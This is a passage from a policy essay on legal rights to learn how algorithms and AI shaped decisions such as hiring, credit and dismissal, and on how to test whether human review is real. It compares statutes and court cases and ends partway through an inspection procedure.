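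A constitutional right can fill a gap in a statute, as it did in French university admissions. Legislators had exempted universities from telling individual applicants about the algorithms they used to sort applications on the national platform, Parcoursup. In 2020 the Constitutional Council accepted that exemption but derived a right of access to administrative documents from the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man. Each institution therefore had to publish its criteria after the admissions round and say how far it had used algorithms. Rejected students could then learn how a university generally made its decisions, but too late to improve their applications that year.

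### Employment rights

Employment law can give the right to each worker, to a works council or to both. A collective right partly answers Huq's doubt that people acting alone can challenge a large organisation, because a works council can compare hundreds of cases, pay for technical advice and raise the matter without exposing an individual employee. Spain's collective right covers algorithms that affect working conditions, hiring and whether people keep their jobs, while Illinois law requires notice to individuals.

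The Platform Work Directive uses both. It requires platforms such as delivery apps to tell workers and their representatives about systems that take or support significant decisions, including systems whose recommendations a manager approves.

The hypothetical employer's works council might learn exactly how the scoring model works while the 9,400 rejected applicants are told nothing, because they are not employees and have no representative on the council. A collective right should therefore supplement individual notice to applicants.

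### Human and constitutional rights

A human right is the hardest form of law for a later government to repeal, but it gives deployers the least specific guidance. In 2020, a Dutch court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, breached the right to private life. One problem was that people had no way of knowing that the system had produced a risk report about them. The ruling ended the use of SyRI but did not set out what other agencies should write in their letters.

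The Council of Europe's Framework Convention is more specific. It calls on states to ensure that affected people can get enough information to contest decisions that an AI system made or substantially informed. But each state chooses how to deal with private companies, so the employer's applicants may be no better off.

No single kind of law covers every deployer and every purpose. The most complete arrangement would impose a duty on public bodies through administrative procedure law and a matching duty on businesses through consumer or data-protection law, and add a collective right for workers to both. A legislature with time for only one statute could follow Colorado in listing the fields of decision covered and naming both public and private deployers, but leave out the requirement that the software process personal data.

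### The American objection: compelled speech

In the United States, any duty to disclose must also comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 act, which was due to take effect on 30 June. xAI argued that an AI model is protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026).

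The US Department of Justice joined the suit on 24 April, its first intervention in a case against a state AI regulation, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues explain in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the department's own claim had a different basis, equal protection. It alleged that the act compelled developers to discriminate based on protected characteristics and allowed them to discriminate to promote diversity. The department mentioned the disclosure duties in its announcement, but it objected there to laws that "force AI models to produce false results or promote ideological bias".

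Cole reports in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* that Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the act, and that the judge suspended the deadlines in the case within hours. Legislators introduced the replacement bill a week later, on 1 May, and it became law within two weeks. The legislature therefore replaced the 2024 act before the court ruled on the speech claim against it. The Colorado General Assembly's summary of the new law lists no duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and leaves that subject to existing law. The replacement therefore removed most of what the Justice Department had attacked, but it kept duties to disclose, which a compelled-speech challenge would target.

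The claim that a model is expression has limited relevance to the right to know, because an employer can tell an applicant that a model scored her without changing the model or the score. The more relevant argument is that the notice itself is speech, and that the state is dictating what the employer says.

The usual reply comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case on lawyers' advertising. The Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service, provided that the duty is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Some later courts have accepted that other public interests can justify such a duty. A sentence such as "software rejected your application before a recruiter read it" seems to qualify, since the employer knows whether it is true and need not express an opinion. The credit-report notices that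 Congress introduced in 1970 are a precedent.

Later cases have made this reply less secure. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the lenient test to notices that California required pregnancy clinics to give about state-funded services, including abortion. It did not question factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the requirement made the companies express views on contested subjects.

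A challenger could use these cases against a badly worded notice. If a law made an employer call its process a "machine decision" when recruiters chose among the top 3,000, the employer could fairly argue that the state had forced it to make a misleading statement. It could add, as Lobel might, that the label makes people distrust a good system. A duty to assess one's own software for bias and publish the verdict would be even more open to challenge, because the company would have to state a judgment. Colorado's requirement that developers document "known limitations" is closer to such a duty than its consumer notice is, though developers give the documentation to deployers, who need it to use the product.

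The safest draft would require only facts about each step of the deployer's own process and let the deployer add an explanation. The First Amendment problem largely disappears for state agencies, because the amendment protects people from the government and gives an agency no right to refuse a disclosure that its own legislature requires.

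## Defining when a machine has made the decision

Whatever kind of law contains the right, its drafter has to decide how much machine involvement triggers it. If the threshold is too high, a deployer can escape it by having someone click "approve", but if it is too low, the deployer has to disclose the use of software in every letter written with a spell-checker.

### From "solely" to any algorithm

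The GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers only those based "solely" on automated processing, so it doesn't apply when a person plays a real part in the decision. The processing can be simple. European data-protection authorities give the example of a speeding fine based purely on camera evidence, which involves no prediction about the driver.

California's regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to make a significant decision "without human involvement", so the word "substantially" adds little and the rule is close to the GDPR's. Human involvement depends on what the reviewer understands, examines and has the authority to change, so just clicking "approve" would not be enough.

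Australia's new privacy principle applies when a computer program makes a decision or does something "substantially and directly related" to making one. It therefore includes decisions that a person makes with substantial help from a program.

Colorado's threshold is "materially influence", which the Colorado General Assembly defined with two requirements. The software's output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision. A deployer might argue that a low score did not affect the outcome for an applicant whom the recruiter would have rejected anyway. The applicant's best answer is that the second requirement lists scoring and ranking as ways of affecting an outcome, so nobody has to prove what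 would have happened without them.

France's duty on public bodies has no minimum degree of influence, so it applies however simple the algorithm and however careful the official.

Whether a decision is covered depends on how little the human did under the GDPR and California's law, and on how much the software did under the laws of Australia, Colorado and France. The two tests give different results when both did a lot. Suppose a recruiter sees a low score, then spends twenty minutes on the application and rejects it. The GDPR and California's law exclude this decision because the recruiter's involvement is real. Colorado's law probably includes it, because the score may well have influenced how the recruiter read the application. A drafter who wants people to learn what software contributed should measure the software's part, because a test of the human's part will exclude many decisions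 that software influenced.

### When a score is already the decision

Under a "solely" rule, a company that only supplies scores can say that its customers make the decisions. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, took that position after a lender refused a woman a loan because of her score. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had scored her. It gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret.

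In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The judges were also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the borrower could not demand the logic behind the score from SCHUFA, the agency that calculated it, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision. The bank could not explain the logic because it did not know it.

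The ruling brings the GDPR closer to a test of influence, but it sets no figure for "strongly". A bank that follows the score in 99% of cases surely draws strongly on it, but this is much less obvious at 70%, and the borrower doesn't have the bank's statistics. The ruling also puts a duty on the supplier of the score, whom the borrower may never have heard of. The American credit-report notice of 1970 solved this problem because lenders had to name the agency in it. A law that follows SCHUFA needs the same rule so that people can identify the company they have a right against.

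Reuben Binns and Michael Veale had described the wider difficulty two years earlier in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), an article on decisions that pass through several stages, some automated and some manual. They identify five complications, and the invented employer's hiring process raises all of them:

- A process can have adequate human input in general and none for some of the people in it. The employer can truthfully say that its recruiters read applications, but they read only 3,000 of them.
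- It is unclear where the decision is. It could be the licence check, the cutoff, the recruiter's choice or the whole sequence.
- The law may look at the effects a step could have had or only at those it did have. The cutoff could have ended anyone's application, but it ended 5,000.
- An early automated step can rule out results that a later human step might have reached. A recruiter cannot invite someone whose application never arrives.
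- Attention to the last step can hide the importance of the earlier ones.

Binns and Veale doubt that courts and regulators can say clearly and consistently whether a machine made the decision in many realistic processes. A statute can avoid some of these disputes by applying its threshold to each person at each step. For example, an employer whose recruiters worked on 3,000 of 10,000 applications could not then use that work to describe what happened to the other 7,000.

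### The letter that was not a decision

A threshold can also fail because of the word "decision". In 2014 an Australian taxpayer, Mr Pintarich, received a letter from the tax office after discussing his debts with an officer. The officer had keyed details into a template, and a computer generated the letter. It said that he could settle by paying a lump sum of about $839,000, including interest. He paid, but the tax office later told him that he still owed interest and that it had sent the letter in error.

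In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges held that the tax office had never decided to waive the interest. In their view, a decision required someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. The letter expressed a conclusion the officer had not reached. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented, arguing that the law could not keep tying decisions to human mental processes as automated systems took over more of the work.

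The majority thought the facts unusual, and the case concerned a badly chosen template, not a machine that assessed anyone. But its reasoning is dangerous for a right to know, because if a decision requires a mental process, the output of a fully automated system is not a decision, and a duty that applies to "decisions" would miss the cases with the least human involvement. Australia's privacy principle avoids this problem by referring to a computer program that makes a decision, which presupposes that a program can make one. Other drafters can avoid it by defining a decision to include any output that the deployer acts on or communicates as a result, whether or not anybody thought about it.

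### Counting the applicants

The table applies each threshold to the invented employer, whose software rejected 7,000 of the 10,000 applicants, including 2,000 at the licence check, before recruiters rejected another 2,400. It excludes any tests based on where the employer is located or whether it is a public body.

| Threshold | Applicants covered | What the number depends on |
|---|---|---|
| "Solely" automated (GDPR) | 7,000, or all 10,000 | Whether the recruiters' part was real |
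| "Substantially replace" (California) | 7,000, or all 10,000 | Whether the recruiters pass California's test of human involvement |
| "Substantially and directly related" (Australia) | 10,000 | Whether the ranking is closely enough related to the recruiters' choices |
| "Materially influence" (Colorado) | At least 8,000, or all 10,000 | Whether the licence check counts |
| Any algorithmic processing (France) | 10,000 | Nothing, since every outcome rests partly on software |

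Under the first two thresholds, whether software decided 3,000 of the 10,000 cases depends on how the recruiters used the list. If they simply invited the top 600, software in effect decided all 10,000 cases, but if they read the applications carefully, it decided 7,000. Only the employer knows which happened, and the applicants would get the same letters either way.

The number of people the employer must tell can also differ from the number of automated decisions. The GDPR and California's rules both require notice by the time the employer collects the data, before anyone knows who will fall below the cutoff. The employer would have to give the general notice to all 10,000 applicants, even if it counted only 7,000 decisions as automated. Colorado's advance notice would go to at least 8,000, but only rejected applicants would receive the later description of the software's role. There would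 be 7,400 of them, or 9,400 if the licence check is included.

Whether Colorado's law covers the licence check is open to dispute, because the law exempts "narrow procedural tasks" that do not generate a prediction or inference about a person "or materially influence" an important decision. The employer would say that looking up a licence number predicts nothing, and that the law also excludes "clerical" uses. A rejected applicant would say that a task must meet both conditions to be exempt, so one that materially influences the decision is covered even if it predicts nothing. The applicant's reading fits the grammar better, and a step that ends 2,000 applications is hard to call clerical. But Colorado's attorney general or a court could disagree, and a cautious employer would treat the check as covered.

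A good practical reason for the right to cover simple fixed rules is that they fail too. For instance, the software may search the register under an applicant's married name when her licence is under her maiden name. If she knows that a computer looked for her licence and didn't find it, she can send a copy the same day. A statute could state that a fixed rule counts as a machine decision whenever it can end an application without a person looking at it.

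### What narrowing the threshold did in California

The California Privacy Protection Agency changed its threshold partway through its rulemaking and estimated the cost both before and after. Its November 2024 proposal covered technology used to "execute a decision, replace human decisionmaking, or substantially facilitate human decisionmaking", according to SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals. In May 2025 the agency dropped "execute a decision" and "substantially facilitate" and added "substantially replace". The agency says in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) that it wanted to focus on a riskier use, simplify matters for businesses and come closer to the law elsewhere. It also removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services from the list of significant decisions.

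Before the change, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary*, signed in August 2024, put the first-year cost of the whole package at $3.5 billion for 52,326 businesses. The rules on automated decisions accounted for $835 million of the $3.5 billion, which also covered cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. According to Privacy World (2025), a law firm's blog, the revised draft cut the first-year cost of the rules on automated decisions by 83%, which would leave roughly $140 million. The agency now expected only 10% of the businesses (5,233) to have to comply with those rules.

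The agency's other headline figure, a fall in the package's ten-year cost from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, is much less informative about the threshold. Audits make up 71% of the lower total, and the agency had also cut the hours it expected each audit to take. Automated decisions account for about $448 million, or 9%. The agency based its estimate that 10% of firms would be covered on its own "knowledge and expertise" rather than a survey, so the savings are no more reliable than that judgment.

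Genest and Williams (2024) had argued in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, a memo commissioned by the California Chamber of Commerce, that the agency's first estimate was too low. They objected that it counted only businesses with employees in the state, although companies elsewhere that sell to Californians would also have to comply. They also said it used wages without benefits or overtime, which add 30% or more to hourly labor costs, and left out the ongoing expense of handling opt-outs, answering questions and running a manual process alongside each automated one.

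The last objection is partly unfair, since the agency did allow between $125 million and $250 million a year for automated decisions after the first year. But those amounts are 15% and 30% of the first-year cost, and the agency used the same percentages for audits and risk assessments, which suggests it applied a rule of thumb rather than estimating how many people would ask questions or opt out. The most expensive items on the critics' list, such as a parallel manual process, come from the right to opt out, so a drafter can't use California's figures to estimate the cost of a duty only to tell people.

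Industry groups still objected after the rules were narrowed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) argued in June that many of the rules exceeded the agency's authority and would be especially burdensome for small businesses. The state's realtors, in a letter published by the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025), accepted that the definitions were somewhat clearer but said the structure and its potential burdens had not changed. When the agency approved the rules in July, CalChamber (2025) complained of a "paper-thin economic analysis".

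Unions and civil-rights groups objected in EPIC's *Coalition Comment to the CPPA on Rulemaking* (2025) that an employer could "self-certify itself out of coverage" by deciding that its system did not replace human judgment. They added that even fewer than 10% of workers would be protected, since a covered firm does not use such systems on everyone. The California Privacy Protection Agency replied in *FSOR Appendix B*, its published responses to comments, that a business using covered technology cannot escape coverage by certifying otherwise, because doing so would break the law.

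The agency is right about the law, but its answer misses the coalition's main point. An employer that thinks its system falls below the threshold tells nobody about it, so no worker can dispute the classification. Any law has this problem if it uses the same threshold to define the duty and to decide who is told about the system. This is a strong reason to set the threshold for telling people lower than the threshold for more expensive rights.

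The agency's estimates do not show whether the savings were worth it, because they include the money businesses saved through the narrower threshold but not whatever applicants and employees lost. The agency said that it could not reliably quantify the benefits to consumers. The only benefit it valued was the reduction in cybercrime, which is unrelated to telling people how a decision was made.

### Summaries and drafts

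Most of these definitions suit software that produces a score. Language models often produce prose, which can influence a decision without looking like a recommendation.

Suppose the employer's recruiters stop opening applications and instead read a five-line summary of each one, written by a language model. The model gives no score. One applicant's summary leaves out two years of unpaid work that would have met the experience requirement, and the recruiter rejects her. A person made that decision and may have thought hard about it, but used only the information the software had selected.

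Colorado would probably not require the employer to tell the applicant that software summarized her application. The Colorado General Assembly excluded tools that a person uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. A second exclusion covers summaries, but only if the system produces no score, recommendation, classification "or other inference" that materially influences the outcome. The same model may write a summary for one applicant, such as "worked at two hospitals," and an inference for another, such as "limited hospital experience." The employer would have to read the summaries to know which law applied to them.

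Drafting tools are even harder to classify. If an official refuses a benefit and then has a model write the letter, the model played no part in the decision. If the model reads the file first and drafts a refusal with reasons, and the official signs it, the draft is in effect a recommendation. Colorado's first exclusion mentions drafting and its second does not, so a deployer would rely on the first and argue that the tool only drafts. The claimant would reply that a tool that proposes the result does more than draft.

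The other thresholds deal with this case in different ways. In California, the outcome depends on the official's involvement. Under the GDPR, a court might extend SCHUFA and ask whether officials draw strongly on the drafts, as they probably do if they sign nearly all of them unchanged. France's wording could cover the summary as well as the draft if the authority based its decision on them.

A better exemption would depend on what the tool does in the decision process, not on the kind of text it produces. Software that translates a letter or writes up a decision someone has already made could stay exempt. A summary should not be exempt if the decision-maker reads it instead of the original, nor should a draft that proposes an outcome nobody has yet chosen. The deployer can record the facts needed to apply both tests, such as whether the recruiter opened the application.

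Keyword searches raise a similar question with much older technology. A commenter asked the California Privacy Protection Agency to exempt the "search term software" that recruiters use to narrow a pool of candidates. The agency refused, saying that the rules would apply if a business used such software to make a significant decision without human involvement. If a recruiter searches 3,000 applications for "forklift" and reads only the 400 that appear, the recruiter has chosen the word, but the software has removed the other 2,600 applicants, including any who wrote "lift truck" instead. Those applicants are in much the same position as the ones without a licence.

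### AI agents

An AI agent is a program that plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal, using other software. For example, a manager might tell an agent to fill ten interview slots. The agent could search the applications, discard some, email candidates with questions, compare their answers and book the interviews, without producing anything called a score.

One commenter complained that California's definition could cover agents that automate routine business functions. The agency replied that the rules apply to the extent that a business uses such a tool to make a significant decision about a consumer. That is sensible, because coverage then depends on what the agent does rather than what the product is called. Colorado similarly excludes "workflow management" and "administrative routing" only when they do not materially influence who gets selected, so an employer cannot exempt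 a hiring agent by calling it a workflow tool.

Agents expose a weakness in thresholds based on the final step. If the manager carefully reads the applications of the agent's ten candidates before approving them, there is real human involvement for those ten people and none for the other 9,990. Having a second agent check the first one's work does not change this, because that review is also automated. An agent may also choose different steps for different candidates, so the employer cannot describe each person's case from a diagram of the process. It needs a log of what the agent did, including whom it rejected and at what point.

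### A yes-or-no threshold or degrees of disclosure

A yes-or-no threshold is easy to state and gives businesses a clear incentive to put people back into decisions, but it also encourages them to add as little human involvement as the law will accept. Commenters told California's regulator that employers had already done this to get around New York City's law on hiring algorithms. The answers people receive can also be misleading. Under a "solely" rule, the employer would tell 7,000 applicants that a machine had rejected them but would tell nothing to the other 2,400, including someone the model ranked 2,900th.

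Some laws distinguish degrees of machine involvement. Australia requires privacy policies to list separately the kinds of decisions that programs make alone and the kinds to which they contribute. In France, a person can find out on request how much the algorithm contributed to a decision and in what way. California's guidance on notices suggests stating whether the output is the only factor and what role a human plays, "if any", although the state's threshold for coverage excludes every decision in which a human is truly involved.

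A California bill, SB 947, goes further and sets different duties for different degrees of reliance on an automated system. The bill, which awaited the governor's decision in mid-September 2026, would forbid employers to rely "solely" on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*. If employers relied on it "primarily", a human would have to corroborate the output and the employee would receive a notice. The bill would cover decisions that the state's privacy rules miss, but it leaves room for dispute over what counts as relying "primarily" on a system. A manager who gave the software's rating 40% of the weight would not have to tell the employee, and few managers know how much weight they gave it.

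Graded disclosure works better if the deployer reports the steps in a decision and does not have to rate how much its software influenced the result. For example, an employer can check the statement "Software ranked your application 2,900th of 3,000, and a recruiter then rejected it" against its records. The main objection is that people would receive so many notices that they would stop reading them. Exempting software that only stores, sends or formats information can limit this problem.

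A drafter could require a statement of roles whenever software does any of the following in a significant decision:

- ends a person's application or claim, even under a fixed rule
- scores, ranks or classifies the person
- proposes an outcome
- selects or summarises the information that the decision-maker reads in place of the original

This floor would cover all 10,000 applicants, people whom an agent discarded and people whose file a model summarised. It would not cover the letter that a model wrote after an official had decided. The law could then keep the stricter threshold, no real human involvement, for rights that cost more to provide, such as an opt-out or a guaranteed human review. What the 3,000 applicants could demand would still depend on whether the recruiters really read their applications, but the applicants would know enough to dispute it.

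## Checking that the human part is real

If a law exempts decisions that involve a human, an employer who doesn't want to send notices can pay someone to click through the applications instead. An article in the National Law Review explains to businesses that with enough human involvement they can use this technology in California "and thus avoid the burdensome compliance activities". Legislators may have wanted that, provided the involvement is real, but fake involvement is much cheaper. The invented employer's recruiters need 250 hours to spend five minutes on each of the 3,000 applications that reach them. Clicking through the list at five seconds each takes about four hours and still puts a recruiter's name on every file.

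EPIC, a US privacy group, complained to the UK's regulator that earlier draft guidance left open "the simple loophole of a human pressing a button". Lawmakers and regulators have since tried to close the loophole by defining what the person has to do.

### What the reviewer must do

California's test has three parts. First, the reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output and use it to make the decision. A recruiter who doesn't know whether a score of 62 reflects experience or resemblance to past hires fails this part. Second, the reviewer must analyse the output along with any other relevant information, so a recruiter who looks only at the score when the application is also available fails. Third, the reviewer must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A recruiter who needs a director's permission to invite anyone ranked below 600th probably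 doesn't have it.

Businesses asked the California Privacy Protection Agency to replace "relevant" information with "necessary" information, and to drop the review of each individual result. The agency refused, but said a reviewer need not analyse "all" information. Other commenters wanted the rule to guarantee reviewers enough time and resources. The agency did not change the text, saying that analysing an output already includes spending the time and resources needed. This reply is useful to an inspector, but a court may give it less weight than the wording of the regulation, so a new draft should mention time explicitly.

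Colorado defines "meaningful human review", which serves another purpose. In California, human involvement takes a decision outside the rules. In Colorado, review is something a person can request after an adverse decision, and the deployer still owes its notices, so a signature alone gains it nothing if the software materially influenced the result. The Colorado General Assembly requires a reviewer who has authority to approve, modify or override the decision and who:

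- considers the relevant primary evidence that is available, which for a job applicant would presumably mean the application itself
- has training in how to conduct the review
- does not default to the system's output
- can find out the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it, though not source code or other trade secrets

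The third item is the most important and the hardest to prove. A reviewer who agrees with the software in 96% of cases may be deferring to it, or the software may usually be right. Deployers must keep records for three years to show compliance, but the statute does not specify a record that would show which is true.

In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator until this autumn, interpreted the phrase in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under that guidance, the person should review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence the outcome, have the discretion and authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limitations, and consider the data behind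 the decision.

The person should meet these criteria for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked cases have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement. Under the guidance, organisations should also record how the person took part. The guidance is stricter about timing than California's rule, because the person must be involved before the organisation applies the decision to anyone. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) calls a review after a complaint "human intervention", which is a remedy for an automated decision and does not turn it into a human one.

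This guidance is not final. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026, and in November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

The EU relies on older guidelines that its data-protection authorities wrote in 2017 and revised in 2018. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, quotes their central point, that human involvement must be more than "a token review". In a 2019 summary of British and European guidance, the ICO added that reviewers must weigh up and interpret a recommendation and should not "routinely" apply it. None of these texts sets a minimum review time or says how often reviewers should disagree with the machine. That is sensible, since checking a licence takes less time than judging a career, but the inspector must then decide what evidence is enough.

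### Managers who glance at the red candidates

The ICO compared the criteria with how employers recruit. According to its *Meaningful human involvement*, most of the employers it dealt with thought their tools only supported decisions, because managers looked at scores on a dashboard and chose which candidates to take forward. But the evidence suggested that in practice many of the decisions were solely automated.

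In one case study, the tool labels each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can open every candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO regards the rejections of red candidates as solely automated, even though a person clicked to reject each one.

This is the uneven human input that Binns and Veale described, here within a single step. For the invented employer, evidence of how carefully recruiters read the applications of the 600 people they invited shows very little about how carefully they read those of the 2,400 they turned down.

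### What Uber and Ola had to show

Courts have had to decide the same question from much thinner evidence. In 2021 a district court in Amsterdam accepted Uber's account that staff, including a risk team in Kraków, had reviewed drivers' cases before the company cut the drivers off from its app for suspected fraud. The drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that the human part was little more than a symbolic act. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had, and nobody had heard the drivers' side before deciding.

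The court ruled against Ola, another ride-hailing company, in a companion case the same day. It treated automatic deductions from drivers' earnings as automated decisions and ordered Ola to explain both the deductions and its use of fraud scores and earnings profiles.

The Uber ruling helps anyone drafting a test because the two courts disagreed about the value of a company's description of its own process. The district court was satisfied that a team existed, but the appeal court wanted to know what the team could do and what it did in these cases. Only Uber could supply that evidence, so it makes sense for a statute to put the burden of proof on the deployer.

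The Dutch privacy regulator later fined Uber for its practices between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that drivers could be suspended automatically for suspected fraud or low ratings, and that the regulator found Uber had not properly informed them or provided adequate human review. Uber is contesting the decision.

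### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna were signing refusals of claims flagged by a system called PxDx. The system compared the test or treatment on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it acceptable. It passed mismatches to the doctors, who could reject them in batches without opening a patient's file. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "We literally click and submit." Internal records showed that over two months in 2022 the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

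Cigna replied that the system speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap procedures, and that it does not deny anyone care because the review happens after treatment. A refusal after treatment does not withhold care, but the patient still gets the bill. If the software really only matches codes against a list, a doctor may have little to add, and the honest course would be to call the result an automated refusal. Patients would then know to look for a wrong code, whereas they may see no point in arguing if they believe a doctor has judged the test unnecessary.

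An average of 1.2 seconds is damning because nobody can read a medical file that fast. Most cases will be less clear. Suppose two of the employer's recruiters spend a total of 60 hours on the 3,000 applications, an average of 72 seconds each. If they spend four minutes on each of the 600 applicants they invite, they have 20 hours left for the other 2,400, or 30 seconds each, so an inspector needs separate times for rejected applicants.

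### California's rule on dismissals

California has since passed a law requiring employers to check the software. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, over the California Chamber of Commerce's objections to its compliance costs and penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The law covers discipline and dismissal, applies to public and private employers, and takes effect on 1 July 2027. It does not cover hiring, so it would not help any of the 9,400 rejected applicants.

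The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, keeps the bill's ban on relying "solely" on an automated system. It also keeps the requirement that a person corroborate any decision that relies "primarily" on one. If the person cannot corroborate the decision, or concludes that the system's output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. When the employer tells the employee of the decision, it must also send a separate written notice. There it must state that it relied primarily on the system, that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and that retaliation is illegal, and it must explain whom to contact.

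This avoids the main fault of a "solely" rule, because adding a reviewer does not make the notice unnecessary. But the corroboration is weaker than it sounds, because the final act lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the output. An earlier version, described in an analysis for the California Legislature, required the reviewer to carry out "an independent investigation". For example, a warehouse system might recommend dismissing a packer because her faulty scanner shows long idle periods. Her manager could corroborate the recommendation by finding the same idle periods in the scanner log. The act allows the manager to check how many boxes she packed instead, but does not require it.

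The packer may also struggle to find the fault herself. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which collects the official digests of the bill's successive versions, shows that the bill once entitled workers to a copy of their last 12 months of data, but they will now get only a description of it. With a copy, she could have pointed to the afternoon when the scanner recorded nothing while her colleagues watched her work. A description such as "scanner activity, March to May" would not help her much.

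The best part of the act for other legislatures to copy is its rule on the burden of proof. Once someone has shown that an automated system was part of the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. A manager who claims to have given the software's rating only 40% of the weight would have to support that claim. But the rule applies only in a proceeding, and an employee who has received no notice has little reason to ask for one.

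### How often people correct a machine

All these tests assume that a trained person with authority and the right documents will notice when the software is wrong. The experimental evidence for this is mixed and mostly discouraging.

In 2025, Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 kinds of job, with recommendations made to look like an AI model's. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, so did the participants, and they followed severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time. The participants were online volunteers. Real recruiters may do better because they answer to a company, or worse because they have more files and less time.

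Training does not reliably solve the problem. In another 2025 experiment, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a language model, which the doctors could ignore. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on using AI that covered how to evaluate such advice critically. One group saw correct advice, and the other saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored about 85% on average for diagnostic reasoning, and the second about 73%.

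Experience helps more, but even experienced people can be misled by a wrong suggestion, so an inspector can't rely on qualifications alone. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, all groups classified about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists got about 20% right and the most experienced about 45%.

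How a deployer organises the work also matters. Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people a labelling task with AI suggestions and required some of them to correct any error they reported. The extra work led people to accept more wrong suggestions. Employers risk the same effect if they let a recruiter accept the software's ranking with one click but demand a written justification for departing from it. Requiring a reason either way removes this imbalance, but a language model can now write a plausible reason for any decision in seconds, so written reasons alone are weak evidence of human review.

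In real work, though, people sometimes overrule a machine when it is wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A technical fault made the software show wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. The workers had spoken to the person making the report and could see other records. Recruiters who see only a ranking and a five-line summary have no such independent information, which supports Colorado's requirement of primary evidence.

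### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. On this view, the policies do more harm than good because an agency can adopt a system with known faults that an official will supposedly catch. When the official doesn't catch them, the agency and the developer can blame the official.

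This could happen under SB 947, which requires the notice to state that a human corroborated the output. The packer's manager could truthfully sign that statement. The packer would then have a letter assuring her that somebody had checked, which might discourage her more than a letter that didn't mention checking.

Even weak review can catch some errors. On scans that the software gets wrong, a radiologist who is right 45% of the time is still an improvement. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and let the public examine both before the system goes into use. He doesn't propose removing human reviewers. Whether a modest success rate is good enough depends on what the agency gains by adding a reviewer. It is welcome if the reviewer is an extra precaution, but it seems too low if adding one cancels the affected person's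 notice or right to object.

Human involvement should change the content of the notice but should not exempt the deployer from sending it. Where a law gives human involvement greater consequences, such as removing the right to opt out, the deployer should have to prove through testing that its reviewers catch errors.

### A procedure for an inspector

An inspector can check most of this from ordinary system logs if the law requires deployers to keep them. For the invented employer, the inspection could go as follows.

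1. **Choose the files.** The inspector draws a random sample from the 2,400 people the recruiters rejected and another from the 600 they invited. The employer does not get to choose.
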